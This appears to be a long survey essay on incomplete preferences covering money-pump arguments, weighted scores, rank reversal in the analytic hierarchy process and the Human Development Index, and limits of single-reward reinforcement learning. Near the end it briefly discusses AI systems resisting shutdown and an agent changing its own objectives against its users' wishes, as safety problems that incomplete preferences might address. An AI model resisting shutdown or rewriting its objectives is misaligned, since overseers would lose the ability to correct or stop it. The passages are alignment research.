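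| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

They share one pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they rank pepperoni above mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy follow the same pattern as Better-paid law, Law and Music.

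In the original example, the pair receive three random offers to replace their pizza. A smaller version shows how they could gain. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the swap to anchovy and Lorell vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they keep what they have. Lorell's average utility is 2 and Wentworth's is 1.5.

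Suppose they sign a contract in advance. Wentworth agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and Lorell agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises Lorell's average to 2.5 and Wentworth's to 2. The contract gives the pair a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The same contract can be unfair when one swap is more common. If the pair start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, the contract lowers Lorell's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, so that Lorell has to give up the veto only one time in three. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Lorell's average rises to 2.75 and Wentworth's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

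Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is possible whenever a chooser prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. A chooser with no three options like this can already use a score. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because anyone who has them would gain by committing to more complete preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps. Both friends must agree on how likely each offer is. The friends also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless something else sets their preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or an evolutionary process might do this.

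### Thornley's reply

Thornley answers that the friends gain by replacing a short-sighted veto, and that they can do this without completing their preferences. If they have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they can compare mushroom with pepperoni and make both swaps. If they don't know about the later offer, they won't realise they missed anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

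Wentworth objects that people can think ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley replies that they can then compare the chances. Suppose the friends have mushroom, and swapping it for anchovy gives them some chance of being offered pepperoni later. Lorell prefers to swap, however small that chance is. Wentworth values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, so he prefers to swap only if the chance is above 50%. At 60%, both friends want to swap and need no contract. At 40%, swapping would lower Wentworth's average from 2 to 1.8, so a contract requiring the swap would not benefit them both.

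Refusing at 40% is still a mistake under the stronger state-by-state principle, because the pair would never rank mushroom above the pizza they got by swapping, and would sometimes rank it below. But that principle leads to a cycle when applied to the three career agencies.

Committing to one option also does not always reduce the risk of missing a gain. Suppose someone must choose between Law and Music. There is a 50% chance that choosing Music would later bring an offer of Better-paid law. Otherwise, choosing Law would later bring an offer of Better-paid music. If they cannot tell which, they miss a raise half the time whether they always choose Law, always choose Music or toss a coin.

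The contract is most useful to people who can agree on a policy beforehand but will later consider only one swap at a time. Thornley accepts that someone designing a short-sighted chooser might do better to give it complete preferences. The case for completing preferences is weaker for people who can remember their plans, as Petersen's rule requires. Before the friends know which pizza they will start with, they can see that accepting both swaps is better for each of them than refusing both. They can rule out refusing both without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

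### Whether behaviour comes to look complete

A chooser who must remember earlier offers might gradually lose the freedom to pick either of two unranked options. Suppose they choose Music over Better-paid law, then unexpectedly receive an offer to swap Music for Law at the original salary. They cannot rank Law against Music, but Law is worse than Better-paid law, which they turned down, so they must refuse. After enough offers like this, their behaviour might look as if they had ranked every pair. Petersen calls this "trammelling".

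Petersen and Eric Chen argue that making a series of choices does not make a chooser prefer one of two options it could not rank, as long as it knows all the possible choices from the start. They imagine a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it has not come to prefer hay. It is carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily.

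Petersen proves that a chooser who discovers new choices along the way, but no new outcomes, remains free to pick any outcome that was acceptable at the start. If the new choices bring new outcomes, the chooser may lose some freedom, as in the example of Music and Law. But with transitive preferences and no chance events, they can still pick arbitrarily among unranked outcomes that nothing else on the whole list beats. Among the six careers, these are Better-paid law, Music and Teaching.

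Petersen also gives a limit on how much freedom the chooser can lose. It applies when the outcomes fall into groups, so that the chooser can rank any two in the same group but no two from different groups. At least one outcome from each group then remains open to arbitrary choice, however many choices the chooser faces. The original five careers form three such groups: the two law careers, the two music careers and Teaching. Adding Banking breaks the pattern, because the chooser can rank Better-paid law against both Law and Banking but cannot rank those two against each other. Sausage breaks it among the pizzas, because it beats several toppings that the friends cannot rank against each other. The limit therefore does not apply to many ordinary lists of options.

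Wentworth objects that Petersen's argument about known choices only moves the completion of the chooser's preferences to the beginning. The chooser picks one of several acceptable plans and then acts like someone with complete preferences that favour that plan. That other plans were acceptable at the start makes little difference to an observer. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use unranked pairs to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, because the proposal depends on what a system does after it has chosen a plan.

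Petersen replies that one series of choices cannot reveal a complete ranking. Someone offered Law, Better-paid law and Music might choose Music today and Better-paid law if they received the same offer again. A ranking that put Music strictly first would predict the wrong choice the second time. Ranking Music and Better-paid law as equal would explain both choices, but it would also predict that the chooser must pick law after a further raise, which their preferences do not require. Wentworth accepts that choices often do not settle a person's preferences, but proposes testing instead whether the chooser would still refuse to pay to switch between unranked options after following the rule through many rich and varied choices. Petersen's results do not answer that question, because they show which plans remain acceptable, not what a chooser would pay to switch.

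## Reducing several attributes to one score and checking the result

A chooser can fix a score in advance and always take the highest-scoring option instead of keeping track of past offers. This method, called scalar reduction, replaces several attributes with one score. If the score agrees with all of the chooser's preferences, no series of swaps can leave them with something they rank below what they had, because no swap lowers the score. But the score also ranks pairs that the chooser does not, and another score that agrees with the same preferences may rank those pairs the other way round.

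### One score among many

A weighted sum keeps all three of the chooser's preferences among the six careers at any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.7, but may not keep them all outside that range. At 0.9, for instance, Banking scores 8.2 and Better-paid law only 7.95.

Even with a permissible weight, the score has to rank or tie the other 12 pairs, and a small change in the weight can reverse their order. Raising it from 0.52 to 0.56 moves Music from above both law careers to below both, because Music falls below one at about 0.526 and the other at about 0.556. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides how to complete the chooser's preferences.

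A weight also means nothing until someone fixes the units. If pay ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equal weights would put Better-paid law ahead of Music by 44 to 24. To avoid this, people often rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1. That works if the ends of the scale stay fixed, but Mazurek and Calvo note in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) that many methods set the scale from the options being compared.

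### Scores that change with the menu

Suppose we rescale pay and fulfilment separately, so that the worst rating among the available careers becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and give the two equal weight. Better-paid law and Music then tie if they are the only careers available. Now suppose we add one career that nobody would choose. It could be Busking, rated 1 for pay and 7 for fulfilment, which Music dominates, or Debt collection, rated 8 for pay and 0 for fulfilment, which Better-paid law dominates.

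| Careers on offer | Better-paid law | Music | Equivalent weight on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law, Music | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| The same two and Busking | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The same two and Debt collection | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Including busking widens the range of pay from 4.5 points to 7.5, so each point of pay counts for less and Music's low salary lowers its score less. Including debt collection likewise widens the range of fulfilment, so each point of fulfilment counts for less. The last column converts each result back to the original ratings. All three weights lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so the chooser could accept any of these scores on its own.

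The trouble comes from moving between them. Suppose the chooser holds a contract for Better-paid law and does not look ahead. A recruiter makes two offers:

| Careers on offer | Scores | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law (held), Music, Busking | 0.50, 0.70, 0.40 | Swaps Better-paid law for Music |
| Music (held), Law, Debt collection | 0.50, 0.69, 0.50 | Swaps Music for Law |

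The chooser has now swapped Better-paid law for Law, which is the same work at a lower salary. The recruiter can sell the raise back for a fee and repeat the swaps. A chooser with a fixed weight would refuse at least one swap, because the first requires a weight below 0.526 and the second a weight above 0.556. A chooser who foresaw the second offer would also avoid the loss, since they would see that the first swap led to Law.

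Removing dominated options before rescaling would block both decoys, but undominated options can have the same effect. No career dominates Banking, yet adding it to Better-paid law and Music puts Better-paid law ahead by 0.59 to 0.50.

### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

A well-known method has the same weakness. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, a chooser scores options in three steps:

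1. For each criterion, compare the options two at a time and state how many times better one is than the other.
2. Turn these ratios into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion.
3. Average each option's shares, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

Suppose the career chooser treats the ratings as ratios and gives both attributes equal weight. When the only options are Better-paid law and Music, Music has 32% of the total pay and 73% of the total fulfilment, so it leads by 0.524 to 0.476. If a second orchestra offers an identical music contract, Better-paid law now leads with 0.337, against 0.332 for each music contract. The extra contract raises total fulfilment by 73% but total pay by only 32%, so the amount that each point contributes to the score falls more for fulfilment than for pay.

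*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) started the debate about such reversals, which continued with Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas over the next two years. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the literature on the problem back to this exchange. The usual remedy, which Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) credit to Belton and Gear, is to divide each rating by the best rating on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a duplicate or dominated option then leaves the other options' scores unchanged, because it never raises the best rating on any criterion.

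Adding an option that scores higher than all the others on an attribute can still reverse the ranking. When Music and Better-paid law are the only careers on offer, Music leads by 0.74 to 0.69 under this remedy. Adding a volunteer post rated 0 for pay and 10 for fulfilment puts Better-paid law ahead by 0.65 to 0.64. Saaty and Vargas answered Belton and Gear with their own counterexample, in which the revised method also reversed a ranking.

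Saaty and Vargas also argued that a reversal is not always a fault, because new options can change the context of a decision. Someone who values a music contract partly for its rarity may reasonably like it less when a second one appears. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella disagree, arguing that reversals clearly contradict the principle that irrelevant options should not affect a ranking. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals do not invalidate the method, but that its users need to identify the situations that suit it. The argument from context is weak as a general defence, because the calculation lowers the scores of duplicates whether or not the chooser cares about rarity, and a chooser who does care can list rarity as an attribute.

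Rankings can also depend on how much weight the method gives each preference. NASA asked astronauts in ground tests to compare 20 possible features of the Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. For each pair, they could mark one feature as more important or the two as equally important. The analysts counted "more important" as a ratio of 2 and "equally important" as 1, although the astronauts had not said how much more important one feature was than another.

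Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the scores for the first six features with other ratios. With a ratio of 2, trash removal ranks just above a room table (0.163 to 0.162), but with a ratio of 6, the table ranks higher (0.147 to 0.137). The order switches between ratios of 3 and 4. They propose multiplying each feature's ratios together and taking a root, and prove that the ranking then stays the same whatever ratio is used to represent a preference. With this method, the table and trash removal tie, because each wins two comparisons, loses two and draws one.

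But the astronauts had compared these two features directly and judged the table more important. The original score contradicts that judgment, and the proposed replacement rates the two features equally. No score could have kept all their answers, because they ranked an additional toilet above the table and the table above trash removal, but marked the toilet and trash removal as equal. The form had no option for "we cannot rank these". If "equal" sometimes meant that, a score could keep all their strict preferences, as the ranking at a ratio of 6 does.

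### Compromises that weighted sums never choose

A weighted sum with fixed scales avoids reversals, but some options never get the highest score. Teaching is one of them, and accepting a wider range of weights would not help, because Music scores higher than Teaching at every weight on pay below 0.6, and Better-paid law scores higher than Teaching at every weight above about 0.44.

On a graph of fulfilment against pay, Teaching lies below the straight line between Better-paid law and Music. Its fulfilment rating is 5, and a career with the same pay would need a rating above 5.78 to rise above the line. So someone who wanted a balanced career could keep adjusting the weights and would only switch between the two extremes.

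Defenders of weighted sums can reply, as with the coin toss between Better-paid law and Music, that the chooser loses nothing on average. Even with Law at the original salary, an even lottery between Law and Music averages 6 for pay, the same as Teaching, and 5.5 for fulfilment, which is higher than Teaching. The reply is convincing for an agency that places 100 people and cares only about the totals, because sending 50 into law and 50 into music gives the same total pay as sending all 100 into teaching, and more fulfilment.

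The argument for using averages is much less convincing for one person with one career. Suppose they need a pay rating of at least 5 to support their family, and know they would quit any job with a fulfilment rating below 4. Teaching meets both requirements, but the lottery is certain to fail one of them. Averages are also a poor guide when different people bear the losses, because the musicians' fulfilment doesn't help the lawyers.

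A defender could answer that the problem lies in the ratings, because a fall in fulfilment from 4 to 3 should count for more than a fall from 9 to 8. Taking logarithms of the ratings has this effect. Adding the weighted logarithms ranks options in the same order as a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings instead of adding them. At a weight of 0.56 on pay, the geometric mean puts Teaching first with 5.54, ahead of Music with 5.43 and Better-paid law with 5.38. This score is also consistent with every preference the chooser holds. It makes compromises available to the chooser, but someone now has to choose the shape of the scale as well as the weight.

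### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made a similar change to its Human Development Index in 2010. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one number for each country. Until then it was a simple average of the three parts, so a country could make up for poor health with enough income. Since 2010 it has been their geometric mean:

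HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each part of the index is scaled from 0 to 1 between fixed limits. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set these at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and at $100 and $75,000 for income, which is converted to a logarithm before scaling. In their example, Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. It scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an index of 0.515. Because the limits are fixed, adding or removing another country does not affect Benin's score.

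However, fixed limits do not make the trade-offs acceptable. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's index would therefore have risen under a policy that raised average annual income by 52 cents but cut life expectancy by a year.

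We can derive the same trade-off for the current index. If Y is income per person and L is life expectancy, the implied value of one more year of life is:

Y × ln(Y / 100) ÷ (L − 20)

For Benin, this is 3,806 × 3.64 ÷ 40.8, or about $340. For Türkiye, it is about $3,500, based on the income of $34,507 and life expectancy of 77.2 years in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025). The result for Zimbabwe was extreme because the logarithm falls to zero as income approaches the lower limit, and Zimbabwe's recorded income was then very close to the limit in use.

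The geometric mean is only partly responsible for the gap between rich and poor countries in the value of a year of life. Ravallion found that this value was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. A simple average of the three parts would have made the value proportional to income, leaving a 460-fold gap. With the current limits, a simple average gives about $390 in Benin, compared with $340 under the geometric mean. In Türkiye, both methods give about $3,500.

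Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, rejected this reading in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives. The trade-offs show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, and societies may value other things too.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new ones irrelevant. He agreed that a high score on one component should not fully offset a low score on another, but preferred a different formula he considered less objectionable and more transparent. Rodríguez is right that an index need not measure everything that matters, but a government that judges its policies by the index accepts its trade-offs,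 whatever the index is meant to measure.

Better data would not settle what the weights should be. Ravallion made this point about a related UN poverty index in a guest post for Oxfam, *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*. When economists add up a household's consumption, they can use market prices as weights under certain conditions. No theory provides weights for health, schooling and income, and people do not agree on how to weight them.

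### Four checks

Before relying on a score, its designer can check it in this order:

1. **Fix the scales.** Decide what the top and bottom of each scale mean before seeing the options.
2. **Vary the weights.** Recalculate the scores across the whole range of permissible weights. Note which pairs change order, and reject any weight that reverses a preference the chooser holds.
3. **Add decoys.** Add a dominated option, a duplicate and an option with an extreme rating, one at a time. The scores of the original options should not change.
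4. **Report near-ties as unranked.** Publish an order only for pairs that keep it across the range of weights.

A fixed scale can still hide a difference if its upper limit is too low. Income above $75,000 does not raise a country's index, and nine countries were above that limit in 2023. If two of them differed only in income, they would tie, even though the richer one dominated the other. The UNDP set the limit deliberately, but a designer who wants to respect dominance should choose a limit that no option will reach.

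Even after the scales are fixed, the decoy test is meant to catch rescaling that the designer does not know about, for instance inside a piece of software. Both of the recruiter's offers would have failed the test.

Two options can have close scores and still be clearly ranked. At a weight of 0.4, Better-paid law leads Law by only 0.2, but it also leads at every other permissible weight, so the order is secure. Music leads Law by 1.4 at a weight of 0.4 but falls behind it at 0.7. At a weight of 0.4, a rule that treated gaps below 0.5 as ties would discard the chooser's ranking of Better-paid law above Law and keep a ranking of Music above Law that the chooser does not hold.

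A small change in the weights can reverse rankings on the Human Development Index. In the 2025 report, Bulgaria and Romania share 55th place with 0.845, and Georgia is 57th with 0.844. Georgia has more schooling than either, but less income and a shorter life expectancy. Raising the weight on education from a third to 36%, and lowering the weights on income and life expectancy to 32% each, puts Georgia ahead with 0.846, while Bulgaria and Romania fall to about 0.843. Unless someone can defend a weight of exactly one third, the three countries should count as unranked relative to one another.

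Sorting scores into fixed categories makes small differences look larger. India's Human Development Index rose from 0.699 to 0.700 in 2025, which moved the country from "medium" to "high" human development, but it stayed 127th of 193 countries (Makhana Mornings, *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged*, 2026). The UNDP called the move a significant milestone (Hindustan Times, *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time*, 2026). The index also uses national averages. According to Makhana Mornings, adjusting for inequality within India lowers its score by about 30%, far more than the 0.001 rise that changed its category.

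Similar scores may hide different strengths. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low human development average 0.62 and those with very high human development average 0.61, but the two groups do well on different parts of the index. Publishing the parts next to the total would let readers see this.

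### Reasons to use a single score anyway

Some decisions leave no time to consider a partial ranking. A self-driving car's software has to choose a path many times during a journey. According to Wang, it usually adds up weighted penalties for risk, discomfort, slow progress, drifting within the lane and energy use, then takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by testing the car in different situations. Nobody claims that these weights are the right ethical judgment about who should bear which risks, but a car that stopped to consider unranked paths would be dangerous.

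A single score also prevents waste across many decisions. Suppose an employer has two offices that can each make a job one point more fulfilling. Doing so would lower pay by 1.4 points in the first office and 0.5 in the second. The first office puts a weight of 0.4 on pay and 0.6 on fulfillment, so it makes the change. The second puts 0.7 on pay and 0.3 on fulfillment, so it refuses. Both sets of weights are permissible, but the employer gives up 1.4 points of pay for an improvement it could have had for 0.5. Any weights the offices shared would have prevented this, because weights that justify the larger pay cut also justify the smaller one. If the employer cares about total pay and fulfillment across both offices, using the same weights matters more than which permissible weights they use.

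This argument does not apply to every set of decisions. Two strangers who use different weights to choose careers waste nothing in this sense, because neither is trying to improve their combined total. Someone making a single choice has even less to gain from a shared weight and can pick among the careers that remain.

The last reason is accountability. *The HDI 2010* (Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi, 2011) attributes the index's popularity partly to its simplicity, and a simple published formula is also easier to criticise. Ravallion could calculate the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe because the UNDP had published its formula and data. A committee that ranked countries by discussion might have made equally questionable trade-offs that nobody could calculate.

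Publishing a formula is not enough if few people work out the trade-offs it implies. Ravallion notes that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed these trade-offs in 20 years, and adds in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that most users would not realise how little weight the new version of the index gave to longevity in poor countries. Designers can make the trade-offs easier to see by publishing, alongside the weights, how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another, with worked examples from both ends of the scale.

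## Giving a learning system one reward to maximise

Engineers also use scores to train computer programs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns a way of acting, called a policy, that brings a high total reward on average. Designers often make later rewards count for less, which is called discounting. If each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

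In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further in 2021 and argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that some forms of intelligence need several separate rewards, and that a powerful system with only one would be too likely to act unsafely. Several theorems now show which goals a single reward can express.

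### Five conditions for a single reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
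|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries are ranked or exactly equal | Choose a career using any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Follow the academic's cycle of three contracts |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change how they compare | Earn as much as possible while keeping average risk below a limit |
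| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Obey instructions first, and earn money only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor | Turn a different way at each of two junctions |

The first four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. With the fifth, the reward needs to depend only on the latest step. At the junctions, whether turning left is correct depends on the previous turn, so the agent needs a record of that turn before a reward of this kind can express the goal.

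Independence is less obvious. Suppose an automated taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average risk at 2 units or less. Fast driving earns 10 with a risk of 3, normal driving earns 6 with a risk of 1, and slow driving earns 2 with no risk. Normal driving is better than fast driving, which breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi must drive slowly on half its trips. Driving fast on the other half earns 6 on average with a risk of 1.5, while driving normally on the other half earns 4 with a risk of 0.5. Both options stay within the limit, so the preference reverses in favour of fast driving.

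A reward gives every policy an expected total, so it ranks or ties every pair of policies. This property, called completeness, rules out the career chooser's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable options.

A defender of single rewards can answer that the agent has to do something anyway, and that any permissible weight will lead it to a career the chooser permits. But once a weight is chosen, the reward doesn't record that other careers were permissible too.

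### A task that no single reward can express

A single reward cannot capture some goals, even though those goals rank every policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider agents with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by the expected total of each reward. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

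One of their examples is a rule that judges each policy by its lowest expected total. Suppose a robot tutor gives one lesson to one of two pupils, and its designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two pupils' expected amounts of teaching. Let a and b be the rewards for teaching the first and second pupil.

| Policy | Expected lessons, first pupil | Expected lessons, second pupil | Lower of the two | Expected reward |
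|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always teach the first pupil | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Always teach the second pupil | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (a + b) ÷ 2 |

The designer ranks the coin toss above both other policies. A single reward could match this ranking only if the average of a and b were higher than both a and b, which is impossible. The designer's preferences are complete but violate Independence, because the designer prefers a mixture of two equally bad policies to either one alone.

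If the robot gives many lessons, it can keep a record and always teach whichever pupil is behind. A reward for doing so would make this the best policy. Skalse and Abate accept that a single reward can make any one policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. They also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment.

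They prove similar results for three other rules, apart from trivial cases. One uses a second reward only to break ties on the first, another counts how many rewards reach a threshold, and the last maximises one reward once another is high enough.

Risk aversion is also hard to express as a single reward. Many people would take a guaranteed $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. Economists represent this by making each extra dollar count for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that rewards given step by step cannot generally do this, because the value of the next dollar depends on how many the agent already has.

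No single reward can express "always be able to return to the start" in every environment, because the instruction concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. A designer with a complete map could penalise every place from which the agent can't return, but would need a new reward for each new environment.

### Learning with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate. After each action, the agent receives a list of numbers, such as one for safety and one for speed. Researchers look for the policies that no other policy dominates, which form the Pareto front. They can train an agent many times with different weights on the rewards, or use a method that learns the whole set at once.

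In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum if agents may choose their actions at random, although many researchers had believed for more than a decade that weighted sums would miss some of these policies. Randomising fills the gaps between policies, so the possible combinations of expected total rewards form a shape with no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates, with a simple choice between actions, that weighted sums can miss undominated options when agents don't randomise.

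Teaching is such an option among the careers. But an agent loses nothing by ignoring it if the agent places many graduates, is allowed to randomise and cares only about averages. Sending 44% of the graduates into Better-paid law and the rest into Music gives the same average pay as Teaching and more fulfilment.

Finding a particular mixture is still difficult. At a weight on pay of 10/19, or about 0.526, every mixture of Better-paid law and Music gets the same score, so the agent might learn any of them. At 0.52 the agent sends everyone into music, and at 0.53 everyone into law. Lu and colleagues point out that nobody knows the exact weights in advance, and that a tiny error sends the agent to one of the extremes.

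They solve this by adding a bonus for randomising, which gives each set of weights a single best mixture. But the bonus can also lead the agent to choose a worse mixture. With a weight of 0.5 and a bonus of half a point per unit of entropy (a standard measure of randomness), the agent would choose Music 51% of the time, Better-paid law 31% and Teaching 19%. A mixture of only Music and Better-paid law would do better on both pay and fulfilment.

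*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) avoids this drawback with a different score. The score multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal on each objective by a weight, and depends mainly on the largest result. With an ideal of 10 on both attributes and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3.5 for Better-paid law, 3 for Music and 2.5 for Teaching, so Teaching ranks first. If the agent may randomise, it does better still by choosing law 42% of the time and music 58%, which averages 5.9 on both attributes.

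Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of this score. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one undominated combination of totals, that every undominated combination is reachable, and that the result changes gradually as the weights change. In tests on eight standard tasks, a single neural network that took the weights as an input had the best average rank among recent methods for covering the front.

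Learning the set directly also has advantages. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each move loses the agent a point. They trained agents with 11 pairs of weights and compared them with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated policies in one run. The methods eventually covered a similar area of possible results, but Pareto Q-learning reached that coverage much sooner. Across their experiments, the agents trained on single scores often lost good solutions they had found earlier and favoured some parts of the Pareto front. But Pareto Q-learning needs a lot of memory because it stores values for every action in every state.

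The weights can also represent uncertainty about the world. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers agents with several possible models of their environment. A weighted sum averages a policy's results across the models, while a worst-case score, like the tutor's rule, uses only the lowest result.

### Wang's identification problem

Learning the Pareto front does not determine which policy to use. Wang argues that agents built to optimise also cannot recognise which of the remaining choices are hard. An agent that maximises one score treats every pair of options as ranked or equal, while one that computes the front cannot tell ties from unranked pairs, because neither dominance alone nor any later step in the usual procedure distinguishes them.

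Wang thinks this matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Suppose a group of ethicists all agree that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are permissible. An agent has no disagreement or doubt to resolve here, but if it uses one set of weights, it will treat some choices as settled that the ethicists do not.

Wang adds that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and we would be suspicious of someone who found that choice easy. This argument is weaker, because people have long relied on software that never finds anything hard. Wang acknowledges this but replies that AI agents are more general than such software and work with less supervision.

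As a remedy, Wang explores giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. With one model at each end of the range of weights, the agent would follow the career chooser's rule and pass the small improvement test.

The proposal shows that the problem lies in how designers build agents, not in optimisation itself, because each model is an ordinary score. The range of permissible weights is missing, and someone has to supply it.

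Two models may also disagree only because they were trained on different small samples of the same people's answers, in which case more data would resolve the disagreement. Wang stresses that the models should represent different permissible weights, not different guesses about one correct set. Designers would need to test which of these the models represent, because the agent's output looks the same in both cases.

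Even an agent that recognises hard choices cannot always refer them to people. Wang accepts that a self-driving car has no time to do so, and says the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military uses. Engineers could still run the models on recorded journeys, find where the models disagree, and make those hard choices in advance. The car would then follow a fixed score on the road.

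If there is time, the agent can ask a person or pick at random. Wang considers a third possibility: the agent could deliberate and change its own objectives until it prefers one option. Sartre's student could do something like this, but Wang knows of no technology that would let an agent do it as independently. It might not be desirable either, since the agent may change its objectives in ways its users would reject.

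### Whether language models escape the problem

A language model asked to choose between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one among Gaudí's buildings in Barcelona may respond that the choice is hard and that neither is better. Wang grants that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly here, because the model predicts text and does not calculate a score for each city.

Training usually scores the model's answers. If a user asks whether Lisbon or Barcelona is better, "Neither city is better" can receive a higher score than "Lisbon" or "Barcelona". A complete ranking of answers therefore does not force the model to give a complete ranking of cities.

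One of Wang's two other reasons for doubt is that a language model only plays the part of a decision-maker, since it has no interest of its own in seafood or architecture. But people often choose for others whose tastes they do not share, and a model that books a flight has made a choice that matters to the traveller.

The evidence does not show that models recognise incomparability. Wang finds that studies comparing models with standard economic theory assume every pair of options is ranked or equal. Studies of moral dilemmas look at conflicts between principles, which can occur whether or not two options are incomparable. Wang also argues that researchers cannot clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty from behaviour alone.

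That last claim is too strong in the case of equality. The small improvement test relies only on answers, so researchers could give it to a model, using a slightly cheaper trip to Lisbon as the improved option. They would need to reword the questions and change their order, because a model might repeat a familiar phrase.

The same approach helps to interpret measures of randomness in a model's choices. Wang rightly says that an even split between two cities could mean equality, incomparability or uncertainty. If the cities were equal, a small discount on Lisbon should move most of the choices there. If the split barely changes, equality is unlikely, though uncertainty remains possible. People's answers leave the same doubt, so this doubt is not a special reason to think that models cannot recognise hard choices.

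Wang also doubts that anyone could collect enough reliable labels to train a model to predict which choices people find incomparable, since most people do not distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from such labels, but the method assumes that people can supply them.

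### Using incomparability to prevent resistance to shutdown

Incomplete preferences may be useful in an agent even when its users' preferences are complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

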